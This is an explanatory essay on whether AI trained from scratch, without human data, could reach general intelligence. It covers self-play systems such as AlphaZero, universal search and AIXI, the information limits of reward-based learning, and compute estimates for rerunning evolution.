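# Learning from scratch: can search and learning reach general intelligence without human knowledge?

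## What it means to learn without human knowledge

Learning from scratch, also called *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate") learning, means training an artificial intelligence (AI) system from random settings, without human examples. Researchers disagree about how far this can go, and in particular about whether enough search and learning could produce general intelligence without any of the knowledge that human cultures have accumulated. Philosophers argued over a version of this question long before computers. Plato held that an untaught slave boy already had knowledge of geometry, while John Locke compared the newborn mind to white paper that experience fills in. Two developments in the past decade have also made it an engineering question.

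In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It began with random moves and practised only against itself, a method called self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

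The other development was the language model, a program that learns to predict text and so can write it. A single model trained on what people wrote can now compose poems, solve physics problems and suggest diagnoses. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts the breadth of such models with the narrowness of agents trained by practice alone, which mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but never moved on to open-ended ones. The dispute is over whether broad ability requires human data or has only happened to come from it so far.

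### The working parts

A neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by connections. Its parameters are the strength of each connection and a threshold for each unit. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) calculates that a network of N units, each connected to every other, has N + N² parameters, so a thousand units give about a million. Learning, in the technical sense, means extracting regularities from data and storing them in the parameters. A training program typically does this by repeatedly comparing the network's output with a target and slightly adjusting every parameter to reduce the error.

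Search generates candidates (moves, programs, genomes), scores them and keeps the ones that do well. Unlike learning, it doesn't improve later searches unless something stores the result. AlphaGo Zero combined search and learning. Its search found better moves than its network would have picked alone, and the network then learned to predict those moves.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which the model usually learns to predict the next item in a sequence. For a leading model, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then refine the model in further stages, often with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

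A prior is whatever a learner favours before it sees any data. Zador illustrates why learners need one by asking how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. Most people answer 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then go to 42, or anywhere else. Since all of these continuations fit the data, a learner needs a prior, such as a preference for straight lines, to choose between them.

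Researchers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. The usual estimate for training a language model, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also adopts, is

C ≈ 6NT

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model reads. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

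### Six channels for human knowledge

Imported knowledge is anything useful that people put into a system. Training data is the most visible part, but people supply knowledge through at least six channels, and closing one doesn't close the others.

Examples are the obvious channel. Before AlphaGo Zero, every version of AlphaGo began by training on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals.

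Rules or a simulator can be more useful than any number of examples, because they let a system practise without limit. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. People wrote the rules of inference into that software, and without them AlphaProof could not have distinguished valid proofs from invalid ones.

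A reward carries human knowledge because a person decides what counts as success. Silver and Sutton compare a health assistant whose advice is graded by an expert with one rewarded according to the user's heart rate and hours of sleep. They prefer the measurements because a system trained on an expert's grades can't learn to give better advice than the expert can recognize. But a person still has to choose which facts about the world to measure and reward.

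People also choose and describe the tasks. The agents in *System-One RSI* (2026) learn real-time tasks without watching an expert perform them, but their designers still had to specify each task's structure, the available actions and which changes matter. A mistake in that description misdirects the agents' practice.

Human knowledge also enters through the architecture and learning algorithm. Convolution, for example, is a pattern of connections that lets a network recognise a shape wherever it appears, so the network has some knowledge of images built in before training starts. The same pattern builds in knowledge of Go, where a local arrangement of stones usually means the same thing anywhere on the board.

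Tuning is the easiest way to overlook human knowledge entering a system. Designers run the system under many settings and keep the ones that score best on a test they chose. This gives the system information about the test, even though no test item enters the training data. The amount is small, since picking the best of 1,024 settings conveys at most ten bits (the answers to ten yes-or-no questions), but it may still decide whether the system works.

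Two systems trained without human examples show how much human knowledge can enter in other ways. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) presented PFLM, a language model trained only on sequences from small, randomly generated programs.

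| Channel | AlphaZero | PFLM |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | None | None |
| Rules or simulator | Perfect rules of each game, used to simulate future positions | A hand-designed generator of random sequences |
| Reward or training target | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Predicting the next byte |
| Choice of tasks | Three board games, with a separate network for each | Sequences whose statistics resemble those of text |
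| Architecture and algorithm | Network layers shaped like the board; built-in tree search | A variant of the transformer, the standard language-model design |
| Tuning | Search settings carried over from AlphaGo Zero, whose team had optimised them | Generator settings chosen for transfer to natural language |

In practice, "from scratch" usually means that only the first row is empty. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero is titled *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, though its abstract makes an exception for the rules of the game.

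The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the exception far too small. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four variables,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and a to almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero did no such thing: its programmers built in tree search, convolution, the rules, and a procedure that exploited the rotations and reflections of a Go board.

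This is right as a description, and DeepMind's own account largely agrees with it. Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge they gave AlphaZero, including the typical number of legal moves in each game. But DeepMind counted knowledge about particular games, while Marcus counts everything the system did not learn. He acknowledges that by his count no system could start blank. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method is best for every problem, so any method that does well on some problems does so because its assumptions suit them.

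Marcus goes further and argues that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its built-in structure. His evidence for this is weaker. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no rules and no tree search, only the screen, the score and the joystick. He suspects that it would have failed at Go, but he had no published test to cite. Some of the built-in knowledge also turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero didn't use the rotations and reflections and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. When the team replaced its board-shaped encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training slowed slightly and the final result hardly changed. Experimenters have to test each piece of built-in knowledge to find out whether a system needs it.

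### Genes, experience and culture

Human adults did not learn from scratch either. Their abilities have three sources, the oldest of which is their genes. Zador points to colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by another deer mouse species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Genes cannot specify all of the brain's wiring, though. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which hold at most a gigabyte or so of information. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the genome could store. Genes instead carry a compact set of rules for growing a brain. These rules are valuable because of the selection that shaped them, which Zador estimates at hundreds of millions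 of years and quadrillions of individual lives.

Individual experience fills in what the rules leave open. A young rat forms a mental map the first time it explores outside the nest. The capacity to form such maps is innate, but the rat has to learn what goes on them.

The third source is culture, which is everything people learn from other people, including language, techniques, mathematics and science. Each of us gets "a huge fraction of our skills and knowledge" this way (*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*). Culture is also cumulative. Generations build up knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) name the mechanisms as faithful copying, innovation, teaching, recombination and "ratcheting", in which a group keeps its gains so that the next generation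 starts from them.

The three are hard to separate in a living person. Species with larger brains tend to do more individual learning and more social learning, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* suggests that the two rely on many of the same mental mechanisms. Adults also bring prior knowledge to every new problem. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while playing games they had never seen, and in 37 of 144 sessions they drew analogies to things outside the game. One player assumed that a green square was the goal well before reaching it and headed towards it, quite possibly because they had learned the convention from other games or from traffic lights.

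A machine that starts from random parameters and reads no human text inherits neither a genome nor a culture, so its training has to make up for both. Zador describes animal intelligence as two nested loops, an outer loop of evolution over generations and an inner loop of learning within a lifetime, and argues that training an artificial network has to do the work of both. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes the same loops, linked by the small genome. Marcus objects to calling evolution a kind of learning, because the word would then cover any change at all, even in rock formations. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since he also holds that evolution builds machinery containing prior knowledge, and a machine without that inheritance must get the equivalent from its designers or its training. In humans, culture amounts to a third loop between the other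 two, because it accumulates faster than genes change and outlasts any single life.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich note that a child is fluent after tens of millions of words, while a language model trains on tens of trillions. They attribute this gap of about a million to one to the prior that evolution gives the child. Their experiment gives this some support. With no real text in its training, PFLM got steadily better at predicting Wikipedia articles in six languages as it read more of them, though after a million bytes it still fell short of ordinary language models. But a better prior can explain only part of the gap. A language model also uses its trillions of words to learn law, chemistry and programming, which a fluent five-year-old does not know and no prior for language would supply.

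### What would count, and three separate questions

General capability here means competence across most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including tasks the system was not trained to do. AlphaZero does not come close to this. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero's design as a general learning architecture, but the method produces a separate specialist for each of three games, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Today's language models come much closer to general capability, although the *International AI Safety Report* calls their abilities "jagged" because they pass hard exams but fail at some simple tasks.

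Another tradition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces to the researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Competence is a more useful measure here, because an inefficient learner could still become capable, and its inefficiency should be counted separately, among the resources it uses. Requiring competence at tasks the system hasn't prepared for still captures some of Chollet's point. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, and a system that needed as much practice for each new job would not meet that requirement. Zador adds that what people call general intelligence is really a specialised set of human abilities, so the measure favours machines built along human lines.

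Whether learning from scratch can reach general intelligence is three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether any process without human data could reach general capability in principle, given unlimited computation. Evolution produced people without a teacher, which is a reason to think so, but it took place in a physical world, and culture also contributed to human intelligence.

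Another question is whether anyone could have enough computation to reach general intelligence this way. A process can be certain to succeed eventually and still need more computation than anyone will ever have, so the fact that it would work in principle is little evidence that it would work in practice.

The last question is whether it makes sense to learn without human knowledge when that knowledge is available. Marcus thinks that relearning everything may be "downright foolish", since each system would have to repeat much of what evolution has already done. Silver and Sutton argue that human data passes on human errors and limits how far a system can progress. A machine trained to reason from the human answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed to test its beliefs against the world to get past that.

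Their argument, however, is only against relying on imitation alone. AlphaProof began with human proofs and then went beyond them through practice, and nothing stops other systems from doing the same. The case for starting without human knowledge has to rest on the narrower claim that inherited habits of thought can keep a system from finding what it would have found without them.

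## What search can find in principle, and why blind search is too slow

With unlimited computation, a machine could find a generally capable program by trying every possible program. It could go through them in order of length, so it would eventually reach any given one. This argument assumes that a generally capable program exists, which follows if a computer could simulate a human brain. It also assumes that there is a test that would identify such a program.

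### Trying every program

Ray Solomonoff made the idea exact for prediction in the 1960s. His prior gives every program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define it, the probability of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p. This is also the chance that a computer fed with coin flips as its program would print x first. Short explanations count for more, but the prior rules nothing out.

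If a program of l bits produces a string of zeros and ones, a predictor that always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it makes at most l mistakes. Each time it guesses wrong, it drops the programs that failed, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's weight of 2⁻ˡ is never dropped, so the total can halve at most l times. A predictor that starts with no data therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence from a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence runs. Leike and Hutter cite a similar result for sequences with some randomness. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes at most E + O(√E).

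The method needs very little data but an impossible amount of computation. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can tell which ones, so a computer can only approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer.

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, is something a computer can actually run. It applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains it by starting with two algorithms. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Levin search extends this to all programs by giving each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time, checking every output and discarding the failures. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search finishes within

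2ˡ × t

steps, the bound given in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The factor 2ˡ may be enormous, but *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A program that sorts a million names costs the same factor as one that sorts ten.

The length of the solution matters far more than the speed of the computer. For a solution of 100 bits, about 12 typed characters, the factor is 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if that solution ran in a single step, finding it would take about 100,000 times the 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train a large language model. For 1,000 bits, about 125 characters or one ordinary sentence, the factor is 10³⁰¹. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had performed 10¹⁸ operations per second since the Big Bang, they would have completed around 10¹¹⁵ operations in total.

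Nobody knows the length of the shortest generally capable program. The human genome holds about six billion bits, and although much of it has nothing to do with the brain, one ten-thousandth of it would still be 600,000 bits. The search would also have to test each candidate on a wide range of tasks, which makes t large. People would have to write that test, so they would be supplying human knowledge through the reward.

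Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's prior from prediction to action. In each cycle, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing what it has seen so far, gives shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that AIXI could be called the most intelligent agent because it maximises a formal measure of performance across all computable environments.

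AIXI's guarantee is weaker than this suggests. Hutter proved that no other agent can earn more reward than AIXI in one environment without earning less in another, so AIXI could still perform very poorly in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although a purpose-built driving system would do worse than AIXI at everything else.

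No computer can run AIXI either. Leike and Hutter proved that it is not even "limit computable", meaning no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that always settles on the right one. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and a computer refining its estimates may never establish that the gap between them is zero. Another is that Hutter's original definition, when it has no fixed end date, counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both faults by changing the definition and accepting any action within a small margin of the best. Guesses at this version do settle, but nobody can know in advance how long they will take. Hutter also reports that a practical approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a very simple form of poker without being told the rules. These are small problems, so the results are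 little guide to how much more computation larger ones would need.

### What a pass or a fail can teach

The number of possibilities grows exponentially in trial and error too. Suppose a task has 20 steps with four options at each, only one sequence of choices works, and the learner finds out whether it succeeded only at the end. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible sequences, so at a thousand random attempts per second, success would take 35 years on average. A person who demonstrates the correct sequence once gives the learner two bits per step, or 40 bits in total, and the learner no longer has to search.

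Remembering past failures hardly helps, because each one rules out only a single answer. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that when all k-bit answers are equally likely and a checker only accepts or rejects whole answers, a learner needs 2ᵏ − 1 checks to be certain of success. Advance information helps much more, since each well-chosen bit halves the number of checks. For example, if a task takes twenty steps with four options at each, a learner who already knew the first ten steps would face about a million sequences instead of a trillion.

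Information theory puts a limit on what the average attempt can teach. If a learner succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail result carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches one bit when p is a half. When one try in a thousand succeeds, the first term is 0.0100 and the second 0.0014, so an episode (one complete attempt) teaches at most about 0.011 bits. Showing the learner the right answer would supply log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, nearly 900 times as much. The average also conceals how unevenly the information arrives. Each failure is worth 0.0014 bits and the rare success ten. In the 20-step task, a learner gets practically nothing for a trillion attempts and then 40 bits at once.

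The gradient, the correction that training makes to a model's parameters, shrinks in a similar way. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the gradient's expected squared size is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This is largest when half the attempts succeed, and about 250 times smaller when one in a thousand does.

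These limits became a practical concern when developers began using reinforcement learning heavily on language models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. In pretraining, each token of text provides up to 16 bits of information at first and perhaps three later on. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on the longest tasks, before it receives a single bit. The essay notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that finer-grained rewards would raise them.

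An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, fits this accounting. Researchers kept the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model fixed and trained only a small add-on with about three million. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning worked as well with the add-on as it did when training the whole model. Training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, well within the add-on's capacity. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

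The strongest criticism of counting bits is that it ignores whether the information is relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often improves a language model markedly within ten training steps, which pretraining never does. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to whether it can finish a given task, while a pass or fail result is entirely about that. The essay adds that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than rewarding success, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

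This explains why reinforcement learning works on models that are already capable, but it gives no reason to expect it to work from scratch. The same essay acknowledges that rewards provide too few bits to learn a language from scratch, and that a model must sometimes succeed before rewards can improve it. However, the limit of one bit per episode applies only to pass/fail feedback. AlphaGo Zero's search gave its network a better move to imitate at every turn, so each game provided far more information than who won.

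### Ways out of the exponential

The most direct remedy is partial credit. Suppose the learner in the 20-step task gets a pass or a fail after every b steps and can keep the steps that pass. It then needs at most (20/b) × 4ᵇ attempts.

| When the learner gets feedback | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| After every 10 steps | about 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| After every 5 steps | 4,096 |
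| After every step | 80 |

A learner can also get partial credit without intermediate tests if each correct step makes final success more likely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that already has the necessary skills and must learn which to use at each step. If the right skill always has a clear advantage, the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the number of steps.

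Their counterexample is parity. In a version with 20 switches, a light comes on when an odd number of the switches in some hidden group are on. Any wrong guess about the group predicts the light correctly half the time, so a nearly right guess does no better than a completely wrong one. When a model starts from random choices, the advantage of a correct step is one part in 2¹⁹, and the training time grows exponentially with the number of switches. Barzilai and colleagues think real reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a language model can often recover from a wrong step. That is plausible, but they leave measuring the advantage in real models as an open problem. They also show that partial credit can mislead. In one toy problem, a model that at first chooses the right skill less than a third of the time settles on a method that works only half the time.

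When the environment gives no partial credit, a learner can try to give itself some by learning to score unfinished attempts, as a chess program scores a position mid-game. But it has to learn this from attempts with different outcomes. In the 20-step task, the first billion random attempts would almost certainly all fail, so the learner would have no successes to compare with the failures. Self-play avoids this problem in games such as Go, because one side wins even when both play at random.

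Starting with easier tasks is another way to get early successes. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that updates its state by the same unknown rule at every step, where the learner must predict the final state. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete 1,000 steps without an error about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, but ten steps about once in three. The paper's algorithm learns short stretches first and then joins them, so the starting model only has to succeed sometimes on the short ones. The proof relies on the rule being the same at every step, which makes any part of a long computation a complete short problem.

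Choosing problems well does not always remove the exponential growth in work. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner concentrates on the problems it currently gets wrong. For reinforcement learning, this reduces the work required from roughly dC/ε to dC + d/ε, where d measures the complexity of the models under consideration, ε is the target error rate, and C grows as correct solutions become rarer in the starting model's output. The reduction is large when the target error rate is low. But the work still grows with C, which is exponential in the length of the solution for a model that starts by guessing at random.

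Experiments on language models have been less encouraging. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles, and found no consistent benefit from presenting the easy problems first. On the longest arithmetic chains, one small model scored 28 per cent with the easy-to-hard order and 27 per cent with a random one. However, the random order contained the same easy problems, and this model could solve 95 per cent of the easiest before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order makes little difference to a model that already has some ability, but it doesn't test whether a learner with no ability could do without easy problems.

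Finally, a search can reuse what it has already found, as evolution did. *The New AI* describes a version of Levin search that raises the probability of a program once it has solved a problem, so that later searches try it sooner. Suppose a 1,000-bit solution consists of ten 100-bit parts, each of which solves a smaller problem with its own test. Finding the parts separately takes about 10 × 2¹⁰⁰ program runs instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With a library of 1,024 such parts, the search needs only ten bits to name one, and 100 bits to specify a new program made from ten of them. Blind search still couldn't find the first 100-bit part, so the early parts would have to be much smaller.

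A search can also learn where to look. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) checked 164 million random programs for five kinds of number sequence and found only the simplest kind. A network that learned which programs to propose found all five. But a network can fail to learn from useful information. Yueksel gave a small neural network enough clues to narrow down an answer. With a fixed amount of training, the network used all the clues when the puzzle had five hidden bits and none when it had eleven.

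### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out any general improvement on blind search. If every possible way of scoring a finite set of candidates is equally likely, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average, and none beats picking at random. This is because the scores already found don't help predict the rest.

Almost all of these assignments are patternless. If each 40-bit candidate either passes or fails, a typical assignment takes 2⁴⁰ bits, about a trillion, to write down. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of the 2^(2⁴⁰) possible assignments can be described in 1,000 bits or less. But the problems people care about arise in a world where the same physical laws hold everywhere and similar actions usually have similar results. A method can do well on these problems while doing badly on patternless ones, which nobody needs to solve.

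Even Solomonoff's method assumes that short programs are more likely. This assumption is about as general as one can be and includes no facts about people, but someone still has to choose the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language alters the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages. A 100-bit translator adds at most 100 mistakes to prediction, which hardly matters, but it can multiply the running time of Levin search by 10³⁰.

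Saying that a "sufficiently large" search would reach general intelligence therefore omits the most important quantity, which is how large the search must be. With 10²⁵ operations and one operation per candidate, a blind search can cover a space of only about 83 bits, and a computer a million times larger would add 20 more. Doubling the 20-step task to 40 steps raises the number of attempts to 10²⁴ if feedback comes only at the end, but only from 80 to 160 if it comes after every step. The search needed for general intelligence could fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how much structure the problem has and how much of that structure the search can use.

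## Evolution as a search process, and what it would cost to run again

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so its size is a natural guide to how large such a search must be. It works like any other search. Copying errors and sexual recombination generate new genomes, survival and reproduction determine their scores, and the genomes that score highest supply the next generation.

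*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10⁴⁰ blind trials could test every combination of only about 133 bits, and the human genome has about six billion. Evolution must therefore have had something like partial credit, with slightly better animals leaving slightly more offspring along much of the route.

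### The argument from evolution to machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that intelligent animals are evidence that intelligence can be built, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. He concluded that engineers could expect to match evolution "in short order". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

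The comparison with flight supports the possibility better than the timing, since people watched birds for all of human history before they built an aeroplane. Chalmers's second premise also leaves open how engineers would do it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separate two arguments. The first, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
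2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the last. The step from evolution to engineers needs other support, such as AI researchers' record of solving hard problems. But someone with enough faith in researchers doesn't need the argument from evolution, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that blind selection can't solve. The argument is therefore most useful to people with moderate confidence in engineers.

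The second premise has a different weakness. Any species able to ask whether evolution usually produces intelligence will find that it did so on their own planet, however rare that is across planets. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore doesn't, alone, show that evolution usually produces it.

Shulman and Bostrom's other argument keeps the first two premises but replaces the rest with the claim that people will soon be able to run genetic algorithms with as much selection as produced humans. These algorithms are programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions. The argument doesn't require engineers to understand intelligence, so it bears more directly on whether a machine could reach general intelligence without human knowledge. Whether it succeeds depends on how much computation the search would take.

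### Counting the computation

Genetic algorithms usually spend most of their computation scoring candidates. To score a genome for intelligence, a computer would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it grows, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of organisms. They count only over the last billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

The estimate starts with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, each assumed to have 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals brings this to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or under 10¹⁸ in all.

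The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a model that treats groups of neurons together could cut this to between 1 and 10. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million, and modelling the parts of each neuron separately could raise that to about 10¹⁰. If a neuron costs c FLOP/s, then squeezing a billion years into one year requires a computer with a speed of

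10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a mistake. Their least demanding neuron model has c = 1, which gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s. To reach 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second. Over a year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the corrected range for the whole computation is about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

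The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate multiplies speed by 10¹⁵, which is almost exactly enough to reach the published lower figure but a thousand times too little to reach the corrected one.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate while forecasting transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She called it the evolution anchor. The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the population, she used nematodes, tiny worms of which perhaps 10²¹ are alive at any time. She assumed that each performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s, or roughly one operation per second for each connection in its nervous system.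 The total is

10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is within a factor of three of the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom, but the agreement is partly luck. The two estimates count different animals, and Shulman and Bostrom would have got 3 × 10⁴⁴ if they had used their simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOP/s. Cotra had not investigated her inputs thoroughly, and allowed that the true requirement could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower.

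Another approach starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun instead of counting animals. Ege Erdil converted this energy into computation using Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Real organisms are much less efficient. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain instead and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Using the efficiency of the whole human body, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which they offer as an upper bound.

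Ahuja and Schmidt's bound is softer than a physical limit because it depends on an assumption about ecology. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a brain uses about 20 watts to perform what Cotra takes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that efficiency, 10¹⁶ seconds of sunlight could power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, a million times more than either of Ahuja and Schmidt's totals. Their totals are ceilings only if nervous systems used no more than about a millionth of the incoming energy. That is plausible, because plants capture little of the sunlight and nervous systems use a small part of what plants capture. The inputs are so uncertain that the factor of five between this bound and Cotra's estimate means very little.

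### The cost of a world

These estimates leave out the world the animals lived in. Nature supplied the physics, weather, food and predators, but a computer would have to simulate whatever parts of them mattered. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's anchor. In a separate review, Jennifer Lin wrote that a rerun would also need a range of possible brain designs to search through and simulated bodies to connect those brains to their surroundings. She thought the environment could take up a significant share of the total computation, but didn't estimate how much.

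One reply is to fix in advance how much computation the animals' surroundings would get. If simulating the animals' brains takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, using another 4 × 10²⁴ for their surroundings would increase the total by less than half. Spread over the Earth's surface, which is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that would be about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre. A plot ten metres on each side would get 10¹², which one modern graphics card can easily supply and which is enough for detailed video-game physics. The programmers could also simulate a smaller planet, or use less computation on empty areas.

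Whether this is enough depends on which animals need a realistic world. If 10²¹ nematodes share the same budget, each gets only 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. Giving each worm 10¹¹ FLOP/s would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The plots also can't run independently, because animals, water and air move between them, and keeping neighbouring plots consistent takes memory and communication that the budget omits. Recorded data would be a poor substitute for a simulation, because an animal learns by acting and seeing how the world responds.

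Nobody has worked out how simple the simulated world could be. One blogger estimated that simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list estimates from Sempere of how much compute the world would add, and the lowest is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far too little to change a total of 10⁴¹. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve, then gave up. They noted that even a successful answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might have done, rather than on what it did.

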